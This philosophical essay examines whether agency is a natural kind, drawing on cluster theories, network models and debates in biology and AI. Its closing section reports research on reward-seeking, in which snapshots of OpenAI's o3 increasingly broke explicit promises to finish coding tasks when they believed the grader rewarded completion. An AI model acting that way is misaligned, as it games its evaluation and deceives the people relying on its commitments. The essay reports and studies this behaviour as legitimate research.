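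A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Agency is not a natural kind* says that a natural kind should have either a clear boundary or a clear property that everything has to some extent, and doubts that agency has either. Agency would meet the second condition if it had a mechanism with a measurable strength, and it would have a boundary clear enough for most purposes if few systems had intermediate strengths. But nobody has measured such a strength, so the model shows only that membership could coherently come in degrees.

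### Common causes and networks

In the model, one mechanism produces all the properties, and the properties don't affect one another. Psychologists call this second assumption local independence, and some think it is wrong about mental disorders. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* illustrates the objection with depression, in which insomnia may cause fatigue, which may cause a loss of interest. The influence can also run in a circle. *Perceived Causal Networks* describes how poor sleep might dull a person's pleasure in things, leading to feelings of worthlessness that make sleep worse. Such a loop could maintain depression long after the event that set it off.

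On this view symptoms are parts of depression, as Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) describe them in *Commentary: A network theory of mental disorders*, and depression isn't a hidden thing that causes them. On Boyd's account, a natural category doesn't need a common cause, because the properties in a cluster can make one another more likely. So the lack of a common cause doesn't imply, as the psychologist Eiko Fried infers, that depression isn't a natural category.

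Research on intelligence shows how much a network can explain. People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single factor called general intelligence. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe an alternative in which abilities help one another to grow, much as species in an ecosystem can benefit one another:

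dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, such as vocabulary, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is a limit set by genes and environment. The first term describes how the ability would grow on its own. The sum adds the effect of each other ability j on that growth, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the effect. In the simulations, the limits for different abilities are uncorrelated, so no single source makes some people better at everything. The abilities still end up correlated, even when only a few of them are linked and the links are weak.

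If all the links are equally strong, this model implies exactly the same correlations as a single common factor. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove a similar result for properties that are either present or absent. Give each property the value +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and let s be the sum of the values. In the simplest network, where every property supports every other equally, the formula for the probability of a pattern contains the exponential of s². The mathematician Mark Kac noticed that an integral can replace such a term:

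exp(s²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2θs − θ²) dθ

On the right-hand side, s is no longer squared, so exp(2θs) splits into a separate factor for each property. The properties are therefore independent once θ is fixed, and θ acts as a hidden common cause. The network model and the common-cause model describe the same statistics.

Kruis and Maris show that there is a third description, in which the properties neither influence one another nor share a common cause, but researchers have selected their sample by a joint effect of the properties. Suppose that learning and planning were independent, and that half of all systems could learn and half could plan. A quarter of systems would have both abilities, a quarter neither, and half just one. Researchers who studied only clear agents and clear nonagents, and excluded systems with just one ability as too confusing, would find a perfect correlation between learning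 and planning. The seven test cases aren't a random sample either.

Experiments can distinguish between explanations that predict the same correlation. If a common cause produces learning and planning, blocking an animal's learning directly should leave its planning intact. If the two support each other, blocking learning should make planning worse. If the correlation comes from how researchers chose their sample, blocking one should have no effect on the other, and the correlation should disappear in a random sample. Some results fit more than one explanation. Damage to the medial temporal lobes impairs several abilities at once, which could be because those abilities share a common cause or because the damage affects one ability that supports many others. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that some abilities may be much better connected than others, and they suggest working memory as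 a likely example.

The strength of the links between a kind's properties affects how many intermediate cases there are. In one model of depression that van der Maas and colleagues discuss, stress adds symptoms gradually if the links between symptoms are weak. If the links are strong, a small increase in stress can push a person suddenly from few symptoms to many, and undoing that increase may not be enough to bring the person back. The same network can therefore produce either a smooth range of cases or two separate groups. If the properties of agency strongly support one another, we should expect few systems to stay halfway between having almost none of them and having nearly all. We should expect many intermediate systems if the links are weak.

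### Why family resemblance isn't enough

A common cause or a network gives people a reason to expect one property when they find others, but family resemblance does not. If the four properties kept their base rate of 0.34 but had no mechanism linking them and were completely independent, about 12 percent of systems would have at least three of the four. We can call these systems "quads." No property is necessary for being a quad, yet any two quads share at least two properties, so they resemble one another quite closely.

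But if a system has A, B and C, the probability that it also has D is still 0.34, compared with 0.90 in the example with a mechanism. About 78 percent of quads have D, but this follows from the definition of "quad" and isn't a discovery about the world.

Both "quad" and a natural kind can have exceptions, vague boundaries and no essence. The difference is that the unity of Boyd's clusters is "mainly causal rather than conceptual," according to a remark that Slater quotes.

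### The thermostat and the bacterium

The thermostat has only one of the five candidate properties, goal-directedness, and has it weakly. If degree of agency is the number of these properties a system has, the thermostat is about a fifth of an agent. Excluding it then requires a cutoff, and it is hard to justify setting that cutoff at two properties instead of one.

A better reason to exclude an ordinary thermostat is that its mechanisms are weak or absent. It lacks three of the four mechanisms proposed for living things: it doesn't maintain itself, it doesn't learn, and it has no ancestors that natural selection favored for moving around. The fourth, control by larger structures over smaller ones, might be slightly present, as Babcock and McShea think it is in a hurricane. But nothing in the thermostat connects its goal-directedness to the rest of the cluster, so making it more accurate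 would bring it no closer to learning or planning.

Excluding the thermostat doesn't require a sharp boundary elsewhere. Hampton gives the example of notes on a piano. Notes don't become high at any particular key, but the lowest ones are clearly not high.

This reasoning doesn't exclude every thermostat. Some modern ones learn a household's routine and start heating before anyone comes home. If the learning makes this simple form of planning possible, two properties of the cluster are causally connected in the device. A cluster theorist should then accept that it is a little closer to being an agent, though it still lacks most of what agents have. That seems acceptable for a theory that relies on causes, since a device's name doesn't determine how it works.

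The bacterium is harder to classify. Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent because it meets all three of their conditions, as they think even a very simple protocell does. On the cluster view, the answer depends on which mechanism is considered. Self-maintenance operates fully in a bacterium, while learning from outcomes apparently doesn't operate in *E. coli* at all. Averaging the two and calling the bacterium half an agent would be misleading.

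Many kinds of bacteria swim toward food and all of them maintain themselves, but none is known to plan. If bacteria were half-strength members of a single cluster, each species would have an even chance of having each property, so we would expect some species to plan and others to lack goal-directedness. The actual pattern looks more like full membership in a smaller cluster, which supports the suggestion that there are two clusters.

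### Would any correlated traits do?

Critics may object that the cluster view makes kinds too easy to find. Tall people tend to have big feet, for instance, but few philosophers would call tall people with big feet a natural kind.

We can easily dismiss some correlations as accidents. Slater discusses a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a fair roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row. Someone who watches the first fifty spins and predicts another red will be right, but only by luck. Ruth Millikan concludes that the properties of a kind must be correlated "for a good reason." Slater doesn't think a correlation always needs a reason, but his requirement of stability also excludes the run of reds, because slightly different spins would have broken it.

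The correlation between height and shoe size passes both tests. It is stable, and it has a good explanation, since the same growth processes affect the whole body. But the predictions it supports lack variety, and Khalidi judges a category by how many different predictions it supports as well as by how generally they hold. "Gold" does well on both counts, while "dirt" does badly because sand, oil and soot have little in common beyond being unwanted. The category of tall people with big feet falls in between. It supports some predictions, such as that its members have long arms, but most of them are about size.

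Philosophers have long disagreed about how many predictions a kind must support. John Stuart Mill thought the members of a real kind must share an inexhaustible number of properties. Charles Sanders Peirce replied that one property beyond the defining one could be enough, if it was of permanent interest. Khalidi thinks Mill asked for too many but doubts that one is enough. If Peirce was right, the critics are correct that kinds are easy to find, although many will be of little use to science. If a kind needs many properties, the vagueness Taylor describes returns, and some correlated traits will be borderline cases.

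So the cluster view does let in some kinds, or near-kinds, that support very few predictions. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a category doesn't have to support many predictions to qualify. But agency may be one of these weak categories, which is a more serious problem. In the test cases, only learning, planning and control clearly tend to occur together. To show that agency supports many predictions, as gold does, rather than few, as being tall with big feet does, researchers would have to find other properties that depend on these three. For example, they could test whether systems that learn and plan also tend to explore unfamiliar surroundings or give up sooner on tasks they can't complete.

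## Could agency have a single essence, or be no kind at all?

If learning, planning and control are the only properties of agency that clearly go together, perhaps one of them explains the other two. Agency would then have an essence, as gold does, and the cluster theorist would only have listed the effects of that essence. Other critics, citing the same thin evidence, doubt that agency is a kind at all.

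### One property that explains the rest

A property is super-explanatory if it explains by itself why the members of a kind share their many other properties, as gold's atomic number does. Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, argue that kinds typically have such properties and that this explanatory role makes them essential. They accept that kinds are complicated but think the complications have hidden the core properties that unify most kinds.

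Such a property needn't be inside the thing that has it. Godman and Papineau have argued elsewhere that species have historical essences, which avoids some of the problems that evolution raised for the older view. A tiger that lacks stripes because of a mutation still has tiger ancestors. History helps less with agents, since an alien could be an agent without being related to anything on Earth. An essentialist about agency has to find something else that such different agents could share.

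*Agency as a functional kind*, by the philosopher Majid Davoody Beni, treats agents as a kind whose members share what they do, whatever they are made of, just as clocks all tell time whether they run on springs or quartz. Davoody Beni proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. An agent can represent what would happen if it did one thing or another instead.

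His account draws on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The mathematics of that theory gives a fairly exact way to separate modeling outcomes from merely reacting. Suppose a system receives an observation o and forms a guess Q(s) about the hidden state of the world, s, that produced it. The system's free energy is

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

The first term, which is never negative, measures how far the guess is from the best guess that the system's model allows, given the observation. The second term, −log P(o), is large when the observation was improbable under the model. A system can lower F by improving its guess, or by acting so that its observations become more probable. A thermostat loosely fits this description if we treat 20 degrees as the most probable reading under its model, because it turns on the heating when the reading is lower.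 But the formula only concerns the system's current observation.

Planning requires a system to evaluate actions that it hasn't taken. For each possible course of action π, it can estimate an expected free energy:

G(π) = expected cost of π − information the system expects to gain from π

A crow can look for food in a familiar field or an unfamiliar wood. The field has an expected cost of 1.0 and the crow would learn nothing there, so G is 1.0. The wood has a higher expected cost of 1.4, because there may be no food there, but the crow expects to gain 0.6 units of information. Its G is only 0.8, so the crow should try the wood. The model is called counterfactual because the crow can't be in both places, so at least one of these values is for a search that won't happen.

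Of the seven test cases, this criterion admits the human, the dog, the chess program and, on many tasks, the language model agent. The chess program is an especially clear case, since it does little except generate possible moves and compare where they lead. The thermostat fails, and so does *E. coli*, which never represents runs it doesn't make. The slime mold probably fails too, since there is no clear evidence that it plans. Davoody Beni describes his definition as deliberately flexible and inclusive, so he may admit more cases than this. But if even a bacterium counts as having a model, the criterion no longer picks out anything beyond self-regulation.

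The property is super-explanatory only if other properties of agents depend on it, and some plausibly do. Psychologists can train a rat to press a lever for a sweet food, and then make the rat ill after it eats the same food somewhere else. When they next give the rat the lever, with no food coming out, it often presses much less, even though pressing has never made it ill. The rat seems to combine what it knows about the lever with its new dislike of the food. A model of outcomes therefore helps the rat control its behavior.

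Learning can occur without the ability to model outcomes, and the reverse is also true. Rats that have had very long training with the lever often keep pressing it after the food has made them ill. They have learned from outcomes as much as any others, but what they have acquired is a habit. A traditional chess program can model millions of outcomes without learning from its losses. So the ability to model outcomes explains planning, almost by definition, and a good part of control, but it explains less about learning and nothing about self-maintenance.

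### Essence or binding mechanism?

A cluster theorist may not need to reject Davoody Beni's proposal. Several philosophers hold that each disease has a super-explanatory property, its pathophysiology, which is whatever goes wrong in the body. The pathophysiology explains why the symptoms, test results and response to treatment tend to occur together. De Canson adds that a pathophysiology is a mechanism that binds the cluster, so the cluster is homeostatic in Boyd's sense. If the ability to model outcomes both explains and binds the properties of agency, then Davoody Beni has identified the mechanism that the cluster theorist was looking for.

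They would still disagree about whether an agent must have a model of outcomes. On Davoody Beni's view, a machine that learns, explores and drops habits that stop working, all without such a model, isn't an agent. On the cluster view it could be an atypical one, as mercury is an atypical metal, provided that most of what people can predict about agents also holds for it. Both sides can accept that agency comes in degrees. Someone who thinks agency has an essence can think the essence itself comes in degrees, since a dog may look a few seconds ahead and a person several decades.

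The ability to model outcomes is less obviously a mechanism. A mechanism gives a system an ability, and a chess program's search works differently from whatever goes on in a rat's brain. To call them one mechanism, we have to describe them abstractly, and abstract descriptions can be empty. "Retains what works" applied to natural selection and to training, but it also applied to whatever produced tree bark. Davoody Beni's description is better because it supports a specific prediction. A system that models outcomes should change what it does when it learns that an outcome has become worse, before it has tried the action again. The ability is therefore a good candidate for explaining why planning and control occur together, though not why all the properties on the list do.

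### Does biology need the category?

DiFrisco and Gawne think that biologists don't need the concept of agency, except when studying humans and possibly other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates. They criticize the claims that every organism has goals and that every organism determines its own activity.

Behavior alone doesn't show what an organism's goals are. If goal-directedness only means reaching an end state from a wide range of starting points and despite most disturbances, then death is a goal of multicellular organisms. Biologists can avoid this result by identifying an organism's goals with the outcomes that natural selection has favored. But DiFrisco and Gawne argue that calling behavior goal-directed is then just calling it an adaptation, and biologists already have a good theory of adaptation. DiFrisco and Gawne make an exception for people, who can invent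 goals that have nothing to do with survival or reproduction, such as winning at tennis.

Their objection to self-determination is that it can't be tested. To test a causal claim, a biologist changes one thing and watches what else changes. She can alter a protein or the temperature, but she can't alter an organism as a whole without altering its parts, so she can't check whether the whole organism, rather than some part of it, produced a piece of behavior.

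DiFrisco and Gawne also ask what we learn from saying that *E. coli* "chooses" to digest lactose when glucose runs out. A network of genes with two stable states explains the switch, and some lifeless chemical mixtures also flip between stable patterns. Attributing wound healing to the body's agency doesn't help either, because it doesn't explain why some wounds don't heal.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses them of a category error. He admits that some defenders of agency have offered it as an alternative to mechanisms and natural selection, but he thinks it is better understood as a product of both that biologists should try to explain. Explaining agency this way wouldn't make the term unnecessary, just as biologists still use the word "photosynthesis" even though a chemist could describe each electron transfer separately.

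Ball also points out that natural selection leaves much unexplained. It explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn. If a hungry fox gives up the chase to look after its cubs, we can call that adaptive too. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms prioritize such goals and resolve conflicts between them, and thinks it might also help show what a robot or an AI system would need to be an agent.

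Ball is right that selection doesn't explain how a chase unfolds. His comparison with photosynthesis is more optimistic. Biologists agree about what goes into photosynthesis and what comes out, and can measure both, but they can't yet do this for agency, which is roughly DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint.

A cluster theorist can accept most of the complaint, because a kind isn't an extra cause: being a mammal doesn't add anything to the genes and development that make an animal grow fur. But if we know that an animal is a mammal, we can predict that it has fur and that females of its species produce milk. Similarly, the cluster view implies that species with some of the properties of agency are more likely to have the others, which biologists could test without changing any organism as a whole.

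Another version of the objection is harder to answer: if every organism is an agent, biologists learn nothing new about an organism by finding out that it is an agent. This is a good reason not to make bacteria full members of the kind simply because they are alive. If membership depends mainly on learning, planning and control, "agent" separates some organisms from others. But then the category would cover roughly the animals for which DiFrisco and Gawne already allow psychological explanations, and their dispute with the cluster theorist would mostly be about how many animals qualify.

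DiFrisco and Gawne argue specifically against the claim that agency comes in degrees. Some biologists say that bacteria must have a little agency because complex agents evolved gradually from simple organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. The comparison undermines that inference, but it doesn't show that agency has no degrees. Albatrosses fly better than chickens, and it doesn't follow that wingless dinosaurs flew at all. Likewise, agency can come in degrees among the things that have it even if bacteria have none.

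### Is there an ideal agent?

The LessWrong post *Agency is not a natural kind* accepts that the idea of agency is useful for predicting behavior, but treats it as a construct through which people view a much messier reality. According to the post, people who call agency a natural kind tend to assume that an ideal agent maximizes utility, meaning that it assigns a number to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected number. Humans don't do this, so human agency looks like a poor copy of that ideal.

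The best-known argument for the ideal is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A trader can sell her an apple for her banana plus a penny, then a cherry for the apple plus a penny, then a banana for the cherry plus a penny. She ends up with a banana again but has lost three pennies. According to the argument, only people with consistent preferences are safe from this. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern helped to show that preferences that are consistent in the right ways can be represented by a utility function.

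The post replies that this representation assumes preferences are complete, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or ranks them equal. It borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and being a good lawyer to being a bad one, without having any preference between writing well and practicing law well. If she accepted swaps between careers when she had no preference, a trader could persuade her to exchange a career as a good writer for one as a good lawyer, and then exchange that for one as a slightly worse writer. She can avoid this without ranking law against writing, by refusing to give up her current career for anything she doesn't strictly prefer to it.

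One could object that this policy itself maximizes something. The post's answer is that almost any behavior does, if we can choose what is being maximized after watching the behavior. The money pump was supposed to establish the much stronger claim that every agent must have a single scale on which it ranks all outcomes.

The argument is good, but it doesn't count against the cluster view, because Boyd's kinds don't have ideal members. A wolf with a thick coat and strong jaws is typical, but nobody thinks other wolves are failed versions of it. None of the candidate properties requires complete preferences, either. The post even recommends seeing agency as built up from simpler phenomena such as boundary maintenance, self-modeling and information processing, which is quite close to treating it as a cluster.

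One commenter asked which notion of a natural kind the post meant. On a permissive view, which the commenter associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, agency could be as natural a kind as many other concepts in biology. A stricter standard might rule out too much. The author replied that they wanted either a clear boundary or a clear property that everything has to some extent. Wolves have no clear boundary with coyotes, and no single property measures how much of a wolf an animal is. The author's standard therefore seems to rule out too much, and the author later conceded that "natural kind" may not be a natural kind either.

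The post is more useful as a warning about the grading claim. Someone who hears that a dog is less of an agent than a human may picture a scale with humans near the top and a perfectly rational being above them. The mechanism strength in the earlier calculation ran from 0 to 1, and a strength of 1 meant that the mechanism was working normally, not perfectly. If agents turned out to form a cluster, a human who can't decide between two careers could still be a full member of the kind.

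### Does agency depend on other people?

In *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency*, Kenneth Walden compares human agency to art. He begins with the problem that anyone who argues that agency necessarily has no nature has to say something about what agency is. Jean-Paul Sartre, for instance, thought that the facts about a person never settle how she will live. But then being unsettled in this way is a distinctive feature of agents, so it looks like a nature after all.

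Walden keeps the part about people deciding how to live. He uses Millgram's idea that humans, unlike squirrels, can change from one specialized way of life to another. For example, a woman who draws comics can retrain as a professor of French. Walden thinks people usually create new ways of life by modifying old ones, and that a new one succeeds only if others recognize it. Nobody is a professor of French unless students, colleagues and administrators treat her as one. Similarly, artists have to do something new, but Walden thinks that if it is so new that no possible audience could recognize it as art, it isn't art.

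The philosopher W. B. Gallie described art as "essentially contested" because arguing about what art is forms part of the practice of art, and the argument has no natural end. Walden says the same about human agency. On his view, agency has a nature, but an indeterminate one, since anyone who lives in a new way reopens the question of what agency is. He distinguishes this indeterminacy from ordinary vagueness, which concerns only borderline cases, and from Wittgenstein's claim that games merely happen to have no common feature.

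If Walden is right, philosophers who hope to derive moral rules from the nature of agency will find it hard, but the cluster theorist doesn't need to derive any. In Walden's examples, people disagree about which ways of living count as intelligible or worthwhile. To change from one to another, a person has to imagine the new life, learn its skills and give up old habits, which roughly involves planning, learning and control. These capacities could reliably occur together even if people never stop arguing about how to live. Planning and learning don't depend on that argument, since dogs do both without taking part in it.

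Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, deny that agency is a property of individuals. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and that they do so based on accountability. In some languages, speakers have to mark the one who acts on something with a special ending or particle, which lets anthropologists record who treats what as an agent, and when. They also mention a recent study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to regard it as an agent while others didn't. They conclude that it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency," and add that companies may find such talk convenient because it shifts blame from the developer to the machine.

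They compare definitions of agency using a grid that separates flexibility from accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behavior, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise and blame and having rights and duties to act in certain ways. They apply the grid to six definitions from artificial intelligence and robotics in the 1990s. All six include control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any part of accountability. In his account, an agent that benefits from another's actions may owe a favor in return.

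Computer scientists have left a gap in how they use the word, but this doesn't show that agency is only an attribution. A gold coin is money because people accept it as money, but its melting point doesn't depend on what they accept. Likewise, nobody's opinion explains how a dog finds its way around a fence when no one is watching. Half of Timaite and Castelle's own grid concerns capacities like the dog's, which overlap with planning and control.

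A cluster theorist could even add accountability to the list of properties, at least for humans. People who expect to answer for their actions have a reason to think ahead and restrain themselves, so being held accountable might strengthen their planning and control. Psychologists would have to test whether it does, and a positive result would support the binding claim.

Timaite and Castelle raise another difficulty that is harder for the cluster view to accommodate. They compare a person walking, driving, and sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car. In the last two cases, the same trip requires the same steering and braking, but different combinations of person, machine and manufacturer supply them. Before anyone can check whether the properties of agency occur together in a system, they have to decide where the system ends. An animal's boundary is usually its skin, but with a self-driving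 car it is unclear whether to look for planning in the software, the car, or the car and its passenger together.

### What if there is no answer?

Taylor offers a way to accept much of this disagreement without deciding who is right. He argues that philosophers have used the HPC view both to describe what kinds are like in general and as a "cookie cutter" for dividing categories into kinds and nonkinds, and that it does only the first well. It works badly as a cookie cutter because it leaves open how many properties a kind needs and how finely to describe them. He thinks that deciding whether emotions are a kind requires looking at what psychologists predict and explain with the category.

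Taylor's example is research on emotion in lambs. Emotions plausibly all appraise situations and prompt a reaction, and this general idea gave researchers a reason to look for emotional behavior in farm animals. But the predictions they tested came from narrower categories. An animal that appraises events for suddenness should startle, and its heart should speed up. One that appraises them for novelty should turn and look, and its heart rate should vary. The general category of emotion was somewhat useful, but it was neither clearly useful enough to be a natural kind nor clearly not useful enough. Taylor concludes that there is no fact for psychologists to discover about whether emotions are a kind.

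Agency may well be in the same position. Someone who thinks that slime molds are agents has a reason to check whether they learn. But Boisseau and colleagues tested more specific predictions, such as that a slime mold that had grown used to quinine would still avoid caffeine. Those predictions come from what biologists know about habituation, and calling the slime mold an agent adds nothing to them. Likewise, a biologist uses what is known about *E. coli*'s receptors to predict where it will swim, and a programmer uses a chess program's search to predict its move.

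Taylor's conclusion also assumes that success in prediction is part of what makes something a kind. Realists will resist this, because gold was a kind before there were any chemists, but they can still treat such success as evidence that a category is a kind. The modest predictive record of "agent" would then show only that the case for a kind is weak so far, which seems the better conclusion for now. Psychologists have studied emotion for more than a century, so if the general category still supports few predictions, that is some evidence against its being a kind. Nobody has yet tested a wide range of organisms and machines for all the properties of agency, so the record of "agent" is weaker evidence.

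If the general category of agency fails, researchers could split it. Machery likewise thinks psychologists should stop talking about concepts in general and study three narrower kinds of mental representation. A similar division of agency would fit much of the existing literature. Pacherie (2026), for example, discusses intentional agency, more elementary forms and conscious agency in turn. The rivals in this debate suggest a somewhat different division.

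| Possible kind | What might hold it together | Test cases it would include |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintaining agents | Metabolism, or some other network that sustains itself | Bacterium, slime mold, dog, human |
| Planning agents | A model of the outcomes of possible actions | Dog, human, chess program, and the language model agent on many tasks |
| Accountable agents | The practice of asking for reasons and giving praise or blame | Human, and perhaps other systems if people come to hold them to account |

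Splitting agency into separate kinds would end some disputes quickly. Barandiaran and colleagues could be right about the first kind, Davoody Beni about the second, and Timaite and Castelle could be right that the third depends on other people. A listener would also learn little from the word "agent" alone, just as a jeweler can't tell from the word "jade" which of two minerals to expect.

But smaller kinds don't exclude a larger one. Gold and lithium are separate elements, and both are metals. Taylor points out that neither side can assume that the larger group is or isn't a kind, since that is what they disagree about. Finding out whether the smaller kinds predict one another would help to decide the matter.

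Self-maintenance belongs in the same cluster as planning if it helps predict which learning systems can plan. Suppose 60 percent of learning systems can plan. If the figure is 80 percent among those that maintain themselves and 20 percent among those that don't, separating self-maintenance from planning would lose information. If it is 60 percent in both groups, self-maintenance doesn't help with the prediction, and the case for separate kinds is much stronger. Biologists can't make this comparison with organisms alone, because every organism maintains itself. They also need learners that don't, and for now the only clear examples are machines.

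## Do the properties of agency occur together in AI systems?

No one seems to have measured all the candidate properties of agency in a wide range of AI systems. Researchers have instead proposed scales for describing AI agents, measured properties one or two at a time, and started to explain why training makes some behaviors more common than others.

### Scales for describing AI agents

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung rates systems on five dimensions. Goal-directedness is pursuing certain states in many situations and despite disturbances. Autonomy covers acting without a prompt from someone else and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without help. Planning is the ability to organize actions over a long period. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which for Dung includes reflecting on them.

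On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts moving without a prompt and can affect physical objects, but a chess program looks further ahead, so neither is more of an agent overall.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They divide the first three into levels from 0 to 5. A system's level of efficacy depends on how much it can change its surroundings and whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. A system with limited influence scores 2 if it can only advise people, and 3 if it can move physical objects itself.

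In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose three dimensions of agency that they regard as independent of intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking for guidance, and goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

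| Candidate property | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal persistence |
| Learning from outcomes | Part of autonomy and of planning | Not separate | Not separate |
| Planning | Planning | Part of goal complexity | Not separate |
| Self-maintenance | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate |
| Control of its own behavior | Part of goal-directedness | Not separate | Part of goal persistence |
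| Other dimensions | Efficacy, intentionality, acting unprompted | Autonomy, efficacy, generality | Independent operation, preference rigidity |

None of these lists shows that its dimensions are correlated, because several properties can be needed to describe a system without occurring together. If the dimensions of agency were perfectly correlated, a single number would describe a system's agency just as well. Dung uses several dimensions because he thinks one system can be more agentic than another in some respects and less in others.

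Dung considers four of his dimensions conceptually independent of one another, though all four presuppose some goal-directedness. This independence is compatible with the cluster view, which requires only a contingent connection between the properties. But a correlation between goal-directedness and the other four would be weak evidence for the cluster view, because part of that correlation follows from Dung's definitions. He makes only one firm prediction about co-occurrence, which is that long-term planning will correlate strongly with general intelligence.

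*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) comes closer to the cluster view. It lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Chai and Railton call these a connected "functional kind" because a system that has them all can use them together to pursue a goal over time. For example, a system with goals that represents its options can estimate how good each option is, choose between them, and learn when the result differs from the estimate. Chai and Railton also suggest that, if each capacity is treated as a dimension, clusters of systems in the resulting space might correspond to different types of agent. Finding such clusters would be a discovery about which systems exist.

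### Building the parts separately

Some writers on AI safety argue that people expect the properties of agency to occur together mainly because they do in humans. A person has goals, knows something about the situation, makes plans and can carry them out. Engineers can get each of these from a different source and connect them with software. A navigation app, for example, plans a route, but the driver chooses the destination and drives. In many language model agents, the goal is a written instruction that someone can replace without changing the model.

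The argument shows that the properties of agency can occur separately, but they may still usually occur together. The clustering claim depends on how often developers build planners without goals, or systems that act without planning.

The properties of agency might occur together in AI systems because it may be hard to build a very good general planner that doesn't acquire goals of its own. But they might also occur separately, since millions of people already use software that only gives advice, and they might prefer to keep the goals and the final decision for themselves.

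The result also depends on which systems researchers study. If they study only products sold as agents, they will find that planning, tool use and persistence go together, partly because companies wouldn't call a product an agent if it lacked any of the three. A fair sample would also include navigation apps, spam filters, game-playing programs and chatbots without tools.

### What researchers have measured

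Boddy and Joseph complain that tests of AI agents mix up agency with intelligence. They cite several tests from 2025. Kwa and colleagues gave agents longer and more complex tasks, Arike and colleagues measured how far agents drift from their goals, and Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench tested whether agents stay coherent over long periods. An agent that completes a long task probably has some ability to plan, persist and correct itself. But an agent that fails might have forgotten its goal, or remembered it and been unable to do one of the steps. Scores on long tasks therefore can't show whether these properties vary together unless researchers also test each one separately.

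Results from Vending-Bench suggest that some properties of agency can occur without others in AI systems. According to Boddy and Joseph, agents on this test fail to act consistently and independently over long periods. In October 2025, Reynolds wrote in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many models scored zero for storing new information over the long term. They relied instead on outside databases and on their context windows, the text a model can take into account at one time. In animals, learning from experience and planning tend to occur together. Those models could reason through a problem in several steps, but they kept nothing they had learned during a session after it ended.

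A model's grader is the automated process that scores its work during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on what AI systems pursue, calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves just like a model that does what they want.

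To separate the two, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the work. They used documents rather than prompt instructions partly because a capable model might recognize an instruction as a test.

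They applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also taught the models about harmless preferences, such as whether someone likes double quotation marks. Later snapshots sided increasingly with the grader, but their choices changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two other parties against each other. The late snapshot therefore wasn't just more willing to follow whatever it had read.

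New information about an outcome changed the model's behavior, as it did for the rats that pressed a lever less once its food had made them ill. Very long training often turns the rats' lever-pressing into a habit, but further training made o3 more sensitive to such information. This doesn't prove that the model works out the consequences of its options, since doing whatever the grader likes could itself be a habit. The result does show that a model's apparent goal can be misleading, because the late snapshot seemed set on finishing its task but usually gave that up once it believed the grader preferred honesty.

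The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has in some situations and may lack in others.

If the properties of agency form one cluster, more capable systems should also tend to pursue goals differently from less capable ones. Evidence that such dispositions vary independently of capability would count against this. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 training runs that all began with the same small model and used the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and the rating became its reward. The runs produced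 very different characters. Some versions claimed to have feelings, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Equal starting capability evidently doesn't fix a model's dispositions, at least when the reward has no set standard. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and a model trained for a particular task would have much less freedom to vary.

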